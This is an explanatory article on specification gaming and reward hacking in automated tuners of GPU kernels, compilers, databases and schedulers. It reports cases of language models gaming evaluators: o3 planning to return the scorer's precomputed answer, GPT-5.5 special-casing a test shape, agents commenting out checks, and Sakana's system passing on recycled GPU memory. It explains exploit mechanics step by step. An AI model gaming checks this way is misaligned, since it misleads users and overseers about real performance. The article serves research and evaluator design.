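# Specification gaming in machine learning systems that tune computing infrastructure

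## How automated tuners of computing systems work

In automated tuning, a program searches for faster or cheaper ways to run a computer system. The search may cover the code that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), the order in which a compiler applies its optimizations, the settings of a database, or the rule a cluster of machines uses to pick its next job. Engineers long made these choices by hand, and they still make many of them that way. Hand tuning is slow, and much of it must be redone for every new chip. Wang and O'Boyle (2018), in *Machine Learning in Compiler Optimisation*, estimate that writing a single decision rule for a compiler by hand can take months or years for one processor architecture. A *tuner* is any automated system that takes over such work, whatever its method.

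A tuner is set up to improve a number, such as run time in milliseconds or transactions per second. The number is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the engineers want, which is usually a system that does the same job faster for all its users. Sometimes a tuner improves the number in a way that defeats that purpose. Researchers call this *specification gaming* or *reward hacking*, and how it can happen depends on where the number comes from.

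Nearly all tuners run the same short loop. The tuner proposes a *candidate*, which is a single program, configuration or policy. A separate piece of software, the *evaluator*, runs the candidate, checks its output, times it and returns a score. The tuner records the score and uses the record to pick the next candidate. When the budget runs out, the tuner selects the candidate with the best score. *TUNA* (Freischuetz, Kroth and Kanellis, 2025) describes the standard version for server software. The optimizer begins with some random configurations, tests each for a fixed period under a chosen workload, stores the results in a catalog, and at the end takes the best entry. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents the loop of Google DeepMind's coding agent of that name in six lines of pseudocode: sample earlier programs from a database, build a prompt from them, have a language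 model write an edit, apply the edit, run the evaluator, and store the result.

People supply the evaluator. AlphaEvolve, for example, has been on sale to all Google Cloud customers since July 2026. According to *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), a customer has to provide a starting program and an evaluator, which is a script that compiles, tests and scores each program AlphaEvolve generates. The *specification* is everything that script rewards or forbids.

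### Kernels, reference implementations and speedups

A *kernel* is a small program that runs on a GPU and carries out one step of a larger computation. The GPU runs many copies of it in parallel, each in its own thread. Wang and O'Boyle give the example of a kernel that squares every number in an array. Each thread originally squares one number, but the kernel can be rewritten so that each thread squares two, with the same output. This can save memory operations, but it also leaves less work to do in parallel, and the best number of elements per thread differs between programs and between GPUs. Because it is hard to predict whether the rewrite will help, a person or a program has to time the kernel with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 elements per thread.

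To score a kernel, an evaluator needs a *reference implementation*, a trusted program that does the same computation. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a popular set of 250 kernel-writing tasks whose references are ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. Its evaluator compares the kernel's outputs with the reference's on five random inputs, then times both programs over repeated trials. The *speedup* is the reference's time divided by the kernel's time.

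If the reference squares a large array in 0.50 milliseconds and the rewritten kernel does it in 0.40, the speedup is 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25. A kernel that took 0.625 milliseconds would have a speedup of 0.8, so it would be slower than the reference. A kernel that returned wrong numbers would get no credit, however fast it ran.

A faster reference lowers the ratio. If PyTorch could square the same array in 0.35 milliseconds, the same kernel's speedup would drop from 1.25 to 0.875. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) reports a similar drop for language models. It tested seven models on the KernelBench tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an aggregate speedup of 1.43 under the usual protocol. With stricter output tests and a reference that could use TF32 (a lower-precision number format that lets NVIDIA chips multiply matrices faster), that figure fell to 0.88, and none of the seven models averaged above 1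 at any difficulty level.

### Four kinds of tuner

**Server settings.** A database such as MySQL has hundreds of settings, which engineers call knobs. They control, for example, how much memory is reserved for cached data and how many threads read from disk. A candidate is one choice of values for the knobs. The evaluator runs a benchmark on the database with those values and returns the transactions per second or, for analytical work, the total time for a batch of queries. *DOT* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2025) reports settings with which a database handled about 1,589 transactions per second on one benchmark, against about 609 with the defaults. The settings came from a brute-force search that tried up to five values for each of five knobs. Even with so few of the hundreds of knobs, that meant up to 3,125 configurations and roughly 78 hours of benchmarking.

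Bayesian optimization is the usual way to avoid such a sweep. The tuner fits a statistical model to the trials so far. The model predicts the score of any untried configuration and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The tuner then tries a configuration that has a good chance of beating the current best, either because its predicted score is high or because the tuner has tried few configurations like it. Wang and colleagues found that, on three workloads, a Bayesian optimizer came close to its best result after an average of 57, 118 and 216 trials, which took between 1.2 and 6.9 hours.

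**Compiler passes.** A compiler translates source code into machine instructions and tries to make the result fast or small. LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler framework, does this in *passes*, each of which rewrites the program in a particular way, and their order strongly affects the result. In *CompilerGym* (Cummins, Wasti and colleagues, 2021), the tuner picks one of 124 passes, observes its effect on the program, and picks again. The candidate is the whole sequence, which can include repeats and be any length. The score is the reduction in instruction count, binary size or run time, and it can be scaled against the compiler's own defaults (-Oz for small code, -O3 for fast code).

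Instruction count is a convenient score because it is quick to measure and does not vary between runs. In Cummins and colleagues' measurements, counting instructions took 0.4 milliseconds on average, while measuring run time took 614 milliseconds. But a program with fewer instructions does not necessarily run faster, so a tuner that uses instruction count to improve speed is optimizing a proxy of a proxy. The toolkit also tests whether compiled programs still behave correctly, if they can be run.

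Some compiler tuners run a new search for every program. Given an hour per program, the best of five search methods in CompilerGym beat -Oz on code size by a factor of 1.083. Others use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error to collect more reward, and can then make decisions about new programs without searching again. *MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) trained a model to decide when LLVM should copy a function's body into the place that calls it. The resulting programs were up to 7% smaller than with -Oz, and the model was added to the main LLVM code repository. *Compiler-R1* (2025) trained a language model to propose a pass sequence, call a tool that counts the instructions, and fall back on -Oz if it finds nothing better.

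**Job scheduling.** Data-processing jobs arrive at a cluster all day, and each consists of stages that depend on one another. A scheduler decides which stage runs next and how many workers a job gets. Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters*, handed both decisions to a small neural network called Decima. Here the candidate is a policy: the network's whole way of deciding, as opposed to any one decision. After its *k*-th action the network receives the reward

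*r*ₖ = −(*t*ₖ − *t*ₖ₋₁) × *J*ₖ

where *t*ₖ is the time of the action and *J*ₖ is the number of jobs in the system since the previous one. If ten jobs sit in the system for three seconds, the penalty is 30. Keeping the average penalty low means keeping few jobs in the system, and by a theorem of queueing theory (Little's law) that also means a short average completion time.

An untrained network makes terrible schedules and needs a huge number of attempts to improve. Mao and colleagues therefore trained Decima in a simulator built from measurements of a real cluster running Spark, a common data-processing system. They then tested the trained policy on a real cluster of 25 machines, where it cut average completion time by at least 21% compared with hand-tuned rules. Newer work also trains schedulers offline. *Hybrid Learning and Optimization-Based Dynamic Scheduling for DL Workloads* (2025)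 trains a scheduler for GPU clusters on replayed logs of past jobs because reinforcement learning needs too much data for real-time training. When language models search for system algorithms, the candidates are also usually evaluated in simulators, which can be orders of magnitude faster than real systems, as Cheng, Liu and colleagues note in *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025).

**GPU kernels written by language models.** There are two ways to run the loop here. One is to let the scores change the model. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a language model by reinforcement learning on KernelBench tasks, with the score

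*S* = 0.3 + *T*(reference) / *T*(kernel) if the kernel is correct, and 0 otherwise.

The squaring kernel, with its speedup of 1.25, would earn a reward of 1.55. For each task, the model makes 16 separate attempts of four turns each, with the evaluator's feedback between turns. Training then increases the likelihood of the kinds of output that earned above-average reward on that task. Since a bad draft can lead to a good kernel, each turn is also credited with the rewards of later turns, multiplied by 0.4 for each turn in between. A broken draft that led to the 1.55 kernel on the next turn would earn 0.4 × 1.55 = 0.62 from that kernel. On 100 tasks kept out of training, the mean speedup for the best of 16 attempts rose from 0.53 before training to 1.10 after.

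The other way, evolutionary search, leaves the model unchanged and improves a collection of programs. AlphaEvolve is the best-known example. In *Kernel-Smith* (2026), which applies the idea to kernels, each prompt contains the PyTorch reference and earlier candidates, some chosen for high scores and others for variety. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve on a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models. The candidates were rules for cutting a large matrix multiplication into tiles, and the score was the kernel's run time on real TPUs, Google's own AI chips. They collected input shapes from users, then used half to guide the search and the other half to test the result. The winning rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

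Such tuners are now ordinary industrial tools. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports speedups of 1.5 to 2 on production workloads at Meta, with development time down from weeks to hours. At Baidu, Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, put the general-purpose coding agents Codex and Claude Code inside an evaluation loop for a kernel-writing contest. Across five tasks the mean speedups over the contest's baselines ranged from 1.12 to 29.68. (Kernels that the agents wrote with directions from human experts still beat the ones they wrote alone.)

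### What the evaluator decides alone

GCC, another major compiler, has 502 optimization options in version 11.2. Cummins and colleagues put the number of possible combinations at about 10^4461. That number is finite, but the number of possible LLVM pass sequences is infinite because a sequence can be any length.

A tuner tries only a small fraction of the candidates in such a space, but still more than people will read. Kevin's final training run scored 512 kernels at every step (8 tasks × 16 attempts × 4 turns), or about 20,000 over 40 steps. When the payments company Klarna ran AlphaEvolve on one of its machine-learning pipelines, the search went through nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. If people check any candidate, they check the winner. When AlphaEvolve sped up a piece of compiler-generated attention code by 32%, the evaluator compared each edit with the original on random inputs,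 and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. Such a thorough check isn't always possible. Decima's winning policy consists of 12,736 numerical parameters, which no one can review the way an engineer reviews code.

The evaluator is therefore the only check on almost every candidate. Its result depends on five parts of the specification, and a weakness in any of them can let a bad candidate through. The *correctness test* determines which inputs are tried and how closely the outputs have to match. The *clock* determines when timing starts and stops, and therefore which work is timed. The *workload* is the set of programs, input sizes and data on which the candidate runs. The rule for handling *measurement noise* determines how often to measure each candidate, since its time varies slightly from run to run. In their run-time experiments with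 LLVM, for example, Cummins and colleagues took the median of three runs during the search and of 30 runs for the final result. The *simulator or stated objective* covers the model that replaces the real system, if there is one, and the formula that converts the outcome into a score.

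## What counts as gaming, overfitting or legitimate specialization

A kernel that runs fast at one input size and slowly at all others may be the result of gaming, overfitting to a narrow set of tests, or legitimate specialization for a customer who uses only that size. Run times alone are not enough to tell which. Engineers need to know because gaming calls for a tighter evaluator, overfitting calls for more test cases, and legitimate specialization needs no repair.

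### The behavioural definition

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised that face and earned the reward without stacking the blocks.

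This definition refers only to what the optimizer did and what its designers wanted, so it applies equally to a language model, a Bayesian optimizer and a random search. It also interprets the specification broadly. If a simulated robot slides along the floor because of a physics bug, the bug counts as an error in the specification. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, separates systems that game a flawed training signal from systems that break a constraint of their environment, but describes these categories as somewhat overlapping. Among tuners, a database setting that gains throughput by skipping safe writes to disk would belong to the first group, and a kernel that raises its score by overwriting the evaluator's timer would belong to the second.

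Whether a solution counts as gaming depends on the "intended outcome", which people seldom write down in full. Krakovna and colleagues place surprising solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped block at one end and the Go program AlphaGo's admired Move 37 at the other. They concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. They point out that the flipped block is a success for a researcher who only wants to know whether an algorithm can maximize a given reward.

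### The formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, replace the intended outcome with a second reward function, the true one, and compare how the two functions rank policies. For a tuner, candidates take the place of policies. Let *S*(*c*) be the score that the evaluator gives candidate *c*, and *V*(*c*) its value in real use. The score is *hackable* on a set of candidates if the set contains two candidates *c* and *c*′ such that

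*S*(*c*) < *S*(*c*′) and *V*(*c*) > *V*(*c*′).

Going from *c* to *c*′ then raises the score and makes the system worse. If the set contains no such pair, the score is unhackable. Ties are harmless, so a score that rates many candidates equal can still be safe.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the score is unhackable, because no choice of rooms earns more points than another while being worth less to the owner. If it earns a point only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (1 point versus 0) but is worth less to the owner (1 versus 2). Leaving rooms out of the score is safe here as long as their combined value is small enough. Leaving input sizes out of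 a kernel benchmark is riskier, because a kernel can be arbitrarily slow at an unmeasured size.

Their general results depend on which policies are available. If a policy may mix its actions at random in any proportion, a proxy score is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or when one of the two is constant. If the set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, every true objective has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The finite case is closer to tuning, since a tuner scores a limited number of fixed programs. But the theorem only guarantees that such a proxy exists, not that an engineer's benchmark is one.

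Whether a score is hackable depends on the score, the objective and the set of candidates, and is settled before any tuner runs. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable score need not be hacked, since the search may never reach the bad candidate. They also admit that their definition is strict. It counts a candidate with a poor score and a high true value as evidence of hackability, although a tuner would pass over it. It also counts ranking reversals of any size, so a benchmark can be hackable because it misranks two kernels whose real speeds differ by a thousandth. One remedy they suggest is to ignore reversals in which the true values differ by less than some margin.

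### Two kernels

An invented example shows how much a measured speedup depends on the test set. The reference implementation takes 6 milliseconds at every input size. Kernel A takes 4 milliseconds at every size, a speedup of 1.5. Kernel B takes 2 milliseconds at size 1,024, a speedup of 3, and 12 milliseconds at every other size, a speedup of 0.5. Both kernels always return correct results.

| Sizes in the test set | How the evaluator combines them | A | B | Winner |
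|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | single speedup | 1.50 | 3.00 | B |
| 1,024 and one other | mean of the speedups | 1.50 | 1.75 | B |
| 1,024 and one other | total reference time / total kernel time | 1.50 | 0.86 | A |
| 1,024 and two others | mean of the speedups | 1.50 | 1.33 | A |
| one other only | single speedup | 1.50 | 0.50 | A |

Adding a second size does not expose B if the evaluator averages the speedups. B still wins with an average speedup of 1.75, even though it takes 14 milliseconds for the two sizes and the reference takes 12. The averaging rule is therefore part of the specification, just as the list of sizes is.

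Which kernel ought to win depends on real use. Let *p* be the share of calls at size 1,024. B's average time per call, in milliseconds, is

2*p* + 12(1 − *p*) = 12 − 10*p*.

A always takes 4 milliseconds, so B is the better kernel when *p* is above 0.8, and it beats the 6-millisecond reference when *p* is above 0.6. A company that makes 90% of its calls at size 1,024 should therefore install B, which will average 3 milliseconds. For a company that makes half its calls there, the same code averages 7 milliseconds, which is worse than no tuning. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the same score, taken only at size 1,024, is hackable on this pair of kernels when *p* is below 0.8 and unhackable otherwise.

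Between 0.6 and 0.8, B improves on the reference but is a worse choice than A. This would not be reward hacking as *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines it. Under that definition, hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy does worse on the true objective than a *base policy*, an ordinary way of behaving under which the proxy and the true objective are correlated. In the paper's traffic simulation, for example, high average speed goes with short commutes when people drive normally. A program that optimized average speed had its cars block the highway on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

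Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a definition needs such a threshold because a mediocre result is not necessarily due to hacking. They also object that Skalse and colleagues' definition is too strict, since it requires an unhackable proxy to equal the true reward up to scaling. That objection holds for the set of all policies, but Laidlaw and colleagues do not address finite sets of policies.

For a tuner, the natural base is the reference implementation or the default settings, so the threshold shows whether it would have been better to leave the system alone. But it measures harm, and gaming can be harmless in this sense. Suppose a kernel runs the reference's own code and falsifies the timer. Its real speed is no lower than the reference's, so it never crosses the threshold, although its entire speedup is fake. The two formal definitions are useful for judging a score and a loss, but judging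 a particular candidate also requires finding out how it got its score.

### Overfitting, brittle settings, bugs and gains without headroom

Kernel B could have come about in several ways. Its code may check whether the size is 1,024 and, if so, run carefully tuned instructions, with a neglected fallback for every other size. If the task was to write a kernel for all sizes, this is gaming, because the speedup comes from recognizing the test. Or the tuner may have settled on a tile size that happens to suit 1,024 and wastes work elsewhere. That is *overfitting*: the candidate fits the measured cases too closely, but does not detect or defeat a check. Both versions slow down by the same amount on a held-out configuration, so distinguishing them requires reading the code or experimenting with it.

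A branch for a specific parameter value is weak evidence of gaming on its own. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026), an audit of GPU kernels that language models wrote in an evolutionary loop, accepts a kernel as genuine if it has a separate branch for every announced parameter value and tunes all of them equally well. It objects to kernels that branch and also neglect the unmeasured cases.

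A *brittle configuration* has a score that is accurate under the conditions in which it was tested but stops holding when they change. Suppose a tuner reserves 48 gigabytes of memory for a database's cache on a machine with 64. Users of that machine get the throughput the tuner measured, but on a machine with 32 gigabytes the same setting will exhaust the memory. The mistake is moving the setting without retesting it, unless the engineers had asked for a setting that works on both machines.

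An *ordinary bug* is harder to separate from gaming, because a program can be wrong without being faster as a result. For example, a kernel might skip the last few elements of any array whose length is not a multiple of 32. One way to decide is to fix the bug and time the kernel again. The bug was incidental if the speedup remains, but if the speedup disappears, it came from the skipped work, and the tuner picked the candidate because of the bug. The original edit may well have been an accident, but the result still counts as gaming under the behavioural definition, since the search kept the edit because it improved the score.

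Some real improvements also fail to show up on a held-out configuration. A GPU can move only so much data per second. If both the old and the new kernel run close to that limit at a large size, doing less arithmetic cannot make the new one faster. Gallego grades such results as benign. In one example, a kernel that simulates waves was 1.26 times as fast as its starting version on the measured sizes and 1.00 times as fast on the held-out one, where both versions ran at 97% of the hardware's limit. Hardware limits cannot explain why Kernel B runs at half the reference's speed.

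### Four hard cases

In **profile-guided compilation**, a compiler builds a program twice. The first version records which parts of the code run most often on a sample workload. The compiler uses that record to make those parts faster in the second version, sometimes by making rarely used code slower, though that code must remain correct. Good performance on the sample workload is part of the intended outcome, but the sample can be badly chosen. If a company profiles a benchmark that doesn't resemble its customers' work, the program is overfitted, even though the compiler followed its instructions. As with Kernel B, the specialization is worthwhile when the favoured cases make up enough of the real work.

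A kernel that is supposed to compute in 32-bit floating point can run faster by converting its inputs to 16 bits, doing the arithmetic, and converting the result back. This loses precision, because a 32-bit number carries about seven significant decimal digits and the common 16-bit format carries about three. The 16-bit format also cannot represent anything above 65,504. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA's benchmark of 235 kernel problems, lists this conversion among the exploits observed, but permits it if the input and output formats match and the result stays within tight tolerances. The paper's reason is that some problems do not need the full precision.

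Either position can be right, depending on why 32-bit was specified. If "32-bit" was shorthand for a certain accuracy, a kernel that reaches that accuracy on all realistic inputs meets the requirement. If the user needs the full range and precision, a kernel that passes on small random numbers but overflows on large ones has gamed the tolerance. An evaluator that lets the candidate use lower precision should let the reference use it too, as KernelBench-Verified did with TF32.

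Whether calling a vendor library counts as gaming depends on the purpose of the evaluation. NVIDIA supplies cuBLAS, a library of highly tuned matrix routines. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the KernelBench tasks, lists calls to cuBLAS or to PyTorch's own operators as a common form of reward hacking, because the model "sidestep[s] the challenge entirely". Lin and colleagues' evaluator, however, accepts solutions built on cuBLAS. KernelBench is meant to test whether language models can write kernels, and a library call provides no evidence of that. An engineer who wants a faster product has no reason to object to the call if it really is faster than the code it replaces.

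In some KernelBench tasks, a kernel had to compute the mean of a softmax. Softmax turns a list of *n* numbers into *n* positive numbers that add up to 1, so their mean is 1/*n* whatever the input. For a list of 1,000 numbers, the mean is 0.001. A kernel can therefore skip the computation and write 1/*n*.

This shortcut is correct for every finite input, and a good compiler makes similar simplifications. A real program that needed that value would run faster. But the task is worthless as a test of kernel writing, because a high score on it reflects only a flaw in the task. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed KernelBench, its quality filters removed 43 tasks, some because they reduced to constants in this way. The Stanford lab was more lenient. It kept unusual or redundant operations if they occur in real use, repaired other tasks where it could, and replaced only those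 it could not repair.

METR's filters also caught tasks whose correct outputs were smaller than the error the test permitted, so a kernel that returned zeros could pass. Such a kernel looks much like the one that writes 1/*n*, but it is wrong because its shortcut depends on the test's tolerance and does not follow from the mathematics of the task.

In three of these cases, the verdict depends on a purpose that someone could have specified in advance: which workload matters, how much accuracy the user needs, or whether the goal is a fast program or a measurement of the tuner's skill. If the specification leaves this open, people will disagree about the verdict even when they agree on every fact about the code.

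### Whether gaming requires intent

The purposes so far have been the designers'. Some researchers also consider the optimizer's own reasons, in so far as it has any.

In a 2025 write-up on evaluation cheating, NIST, the US standards agency, argues that the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman's introduction to that write-up, therefore defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it is implemented, in a way that undermines the measurement. Their examples include models that commented out a program's checks so that it would pass its tests. The resulting score is not a useful measure of skill, whether or not the model understood what it was doing. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), raises the same worry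 about validity. Gallego reaches a similar position based on the kernel loop, where no prompt told a model to game the benchmark, and attributes the gaming to selection alone.

A behavioural test for gaming can be based on an agent's actions or on its results, and the two sometimes lead to different conclusions. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, used actions and fixed the definition before analysing any data. A coding agent counts as having hacked if it writes in a canned answer or edits the test files, even if its solution is later correct. Software can detect an edited file without determining why the agent edited it, but this definition also counts agents whose final program does what the user wanted.

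The argument for considering a system's reasons is based on language models, because they can often describe what their users want. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) contrasts them with an older program that learned to drive a boat in circles for points. That program had no concept of a race, so it could not have known that its designers wanted something else. When METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast GPU kernel, o3 planned to return the answer that the scoring code had already computed. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

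A test based on a system's reasons, unlike one based on results, also covers failed attempts. In another METR task, o3 often assumed that the answers were stored nearby and wrote code to read them. There were no answers there, so the code didn't help. METR still counted these runs as reward hacking because it thought training might have instilled the habit, but it acknowledged that the label was debatable.

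The evidence about why models break rules is uneven, however. METR excluded one task from its analysis because models often used PyTorch operations that the instructions prohibited, and METR could not tell whether they were gaming the score or had forgotten the rule. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) argues that hacks are usually deliberate, because models acknowledge a game's rules in their reasoning before breaking them and a model that hacks once almost always does so again. The reasoning is fairly direct evidence where it exists. Repetition is weaker evidence, since a model that had misread a rule would also keep breaking it.

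Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Frontier model evaluations show they cheat* (2026) quotes AISI's definition of cheating, which refers to actions outside the task's scope or rules that a model takes "in order to achieve a goal" by a shortcut. Yet AISI also found that models often did not reason about the cheating in their chain of thought, the text a model writes while working on a problem. A test that required written reasoning about the cheating would miss those cases.

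Some evaluators record both kinds of information. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which grades agents on repairing computing infrastructure, uses a language model to give each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A run scoring at least 0.3 counts as an attempt, a grade that includes mostly ineffective actions such as looking for solution files. A run scoring at least 0.85 counts as an exploit, in which the agent typically planned to satisfy the checks without making the intended repair, for example by restoring a service temporarily. An exploit that also earns the award is a successful exploit. The first two grades combine conduct with apparent intent, and the third adds the outcome. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades incidents partly by how far an agent "knowingly" exceeded the scope its user intended.

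The choice of test affects what engineers do next. Suppose three tuners deliver kernel B to a company that needs all sizes: a random search over tile sizes, a language model that misunderstood which sizes mattered, and a language model that wrote in its plan that only the benchmark size would count. Under a behavioural test, the company responds to all three in the same way, by rejecting the kernel, adding sizes to the evaluator and correcting the reported speedup. Under a test of reasons, it would also give the second tuner clearer instructions and stop trusting the third with work the company cannot check well. It would do nothing further about the random search, which has no reasons to examine.

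*Confusion around the term reward hacking* makes a related distinction between two sources of the behaviour. In the first, training reinforces a strategy because a faulty reward function rewards it. In the second, a model cheats on a task given in a prompt, which it may do even if its training rewards were sound. A better reward function addresses the first problem but may not affect the second. Kevin, whose training reward was the speedup itself, is susceptible to the first, and general-purpose coding agents in a kernel-writing loop are susceptible to the second. A Bayesian optimizer that adjusts database settings fits neither description well, since it has only a statistical model and a list of past scores. A behavioural definition covers all of these tuners, and evidence about the model's reasons can supplement it where a language model wrote the candidate.

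## Programs that pass the correctness test but are wrong

Breaking a program is often the easiest way to make it faster, and the correctness test is supposed to prevent this. Compiler researchers knew how much such tests can miss long before language models wrote GPU code.

### Early searches for faster code

STOKE, which Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken presented in *Stochastic Superoptimization* (2013), searched for faster versions of short pieces of machine code. It changed instructions at random and scored each version on its estimated speed and on how many bits of its output differed from the original's on a set of test inputs. The tests ran fast enough to check a vast number of candidates, but a version could pass every test and still be wrong on other inputs. When a candidate passed, STOKE sent it to a formal validator, which translated both programs into logical formulas and used a solver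 to look for an input on which they would differ. If the solver found one, STOKE added it to the test set and continued searching. If the solver proved that there was none, the candidate was correct for every input. This proof was feasible because the programs were short and had no loops.

GEVO (Liou, Wang and colleagues, 2020) evolved GPU programs by deleting, copying and swapping instructions. It kept fast versions whose outputs on the test data were acceptable, without proving that they were correct. On a standard set of GPU benchmarks, it improved kernel performance by 49% on average, and allowing output errors of up to 1% raised this only to 51%.

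Gaps in the test data are harder to rule out. Many kernels contain a bounds check, which stops a thread from reading past the end of an array. The check takes time on every run, but it doesn't affect the output if no test array has a size that triggers it. A search that deletes the check gets a faster kernel that still passes. In a follow-up from 2022, the same group improved two scientific programs by about 29% and analysed the edits responsible. People can inspect a few winning edits this way, but not every candidate in a search.

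Even a tuner that only reorders compiler passes can produce a wrong program. Each pass is supposed to leave the program's behaviour unchanged, but compilers have bugs, and trying thousands of unusual orders is likely to trigger some of them. Cummins and colleagues therefore built validation into CompilerGym, which can replay a recorded sequence of passes and compare the resulting program's behaviour with that of a trusted build. They also removed one LLVM pass because it was nondeterministic. The same sequence could give different code on different runs, so a recorded score might belong to a program that nobody could build again.

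### What five random inputs can miss

KernelBench's five random inputs all have the same fixed shape. In the original test, a kernel passes if every number *k* in the output is close enough to the reference's number *r*:

|*k* − *r*| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |*r*|

Some allowance is necessary because computers round, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A GPU kernel adds numbers in parallel, usually in a different order from the reference, so even a correct kernel rarely matches it exactly. But the allowance also lets real mistakes pass. If the right answer is 100, anything from 98.99 to 101.01 passes.

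The small number of inputs is a separate weakness. Suppose a kernel is wrong on a share *q* of the inputs that the test might draw. Its chance of passing *n* independent draws is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

A kernel that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes a test of five random inputs 95% of the time. The evaluator would need to test about 300 random inputs to bring the pass rate below 5%.

Even 300 draws will not expose a faulty kernel if the test never draws inputs on which it fails. *KernelBench-Verified* describes an example involving ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The benchmark draws the inputs for this task from between 0 and 1, so the correct output is always identical to the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checks whether the array measures 4,096 by 393,216, as it does in the test, and if so returns it unchanged. For arrays of any other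 shape, it runs a proper ReLU. The kernel's measured speedup was 374, the highest in the benchmark.

A tuner makes gaps in the correctness test more dangerous because it selects for speed. If one candidate in a thousand skips the work and still passes, a search through 6,000 candidates will contain about six of them. Skipping the work is faster than doing it, so the tuner will probably pick one of those six.

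### A kernel that computes nothing

The most extreme case is a kernel that does no work and returns the reference's own answer, which is left over in GPU memory. Requesting memory from the GPU driver is slow, so PyTorch keeps blocks that a program has finished with and reuses them. It does not erase them first, because that would also take time.

Suppose the task is to multiply two lower-triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal. The reference multiplies them and then sets everything above the diagonal to zero. Take a small invented example, with each matrix written row by row:

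*A* = (1, 0 / 2, 3), *B* = (4, 0 / 5, 6), *AB* = (4, 0 / 23, 18)

The product is already lower-triangular, so the second step changes nothing. PyTorch still stores the two results separately. The test then runs as follows.

1. The evaluator runs the reference. PyTorch puts the product in one block of memory and the final result in another. Both blocks now contain 4, 0, 23, 18.
2. The evaluator keeps the final result for the comparison. Nothing needs the intermediate product any more, so PyTorch marks its block as free, with the numbers still in it.
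3. The evaluator calls the candidate, which asks PyTorch for an empty output array of the same size. PyTorch gives it the block it has just freed.
4. The candidate launches a kernel that writes nothing, perhaps because a faulty condition makes every thread exit at once. It returns the block as its output.
5. The evaluator compares the two blocks and finds no difference.
6. The evaluator times the candidate. Launching an empty kernel takes almost no time, so the speedup is enormous.

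Testing with more random inputs does not catch this error, because the reference runs before the candidate each time and leaves the new correct answer in memory. A stricter tolerance does not catch it either, since the measured error is exactly zero. This can happen without anyone knowing how PyTorch manages memory, since an accidental bug that makes the threads exit early is enough.

The evaluator's designers can fix this easily once they know about it. They can run the candidate before the reference and use new inputs in each trial, so that any results left in memory from the previous trial are wrong. Or they can fill free memory with NaN ("not a number", the value that marks an invalid result) before calling the candidate.

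METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (14 February 2025) reports an early case. METR's staff checked their agents' solutions by hand and threw out one that was "way too fast". They believed its output array had landed in memory that the correct reference solution had used, which could still have held the right answer. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists kernels of this kind among the common forms of reward hacking on its benchmark.

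### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

Six days later Sakana AI, a Japanese startup, released a much larger set of results. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that translates PyTorch code into CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU programs, and then uses evolutionary search to make the CUDA code faster. Each prompt contained up to five earlier correct kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest, and several language models proposed new ones. The company ran the system on all 250 KernelBench tasks.

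Sakana announced speedups "as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2025). The project's web page listed speedups of 381x for instance normalization and 147x for the multiplication of lower-triangular matrices. The median speedup was only 1.34x over all tasks, and 1.52x over the 186 tasks on which the system at least matched PyTorch. Sakana also published an archive of about 30,000 kernels, more than 17,000 of them marked as correct.

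Outside users downloaded and timed kernels. They found that the lower-triangular kernel was slower than PyTorch and traced its score to recycled memory. An amended version of the report thanks one of them, @main_horse on Twitter, for helping to show that the system had cheated. It had used a memory exploit in the evaluation code that "allowed it to avoid checking for correctness".

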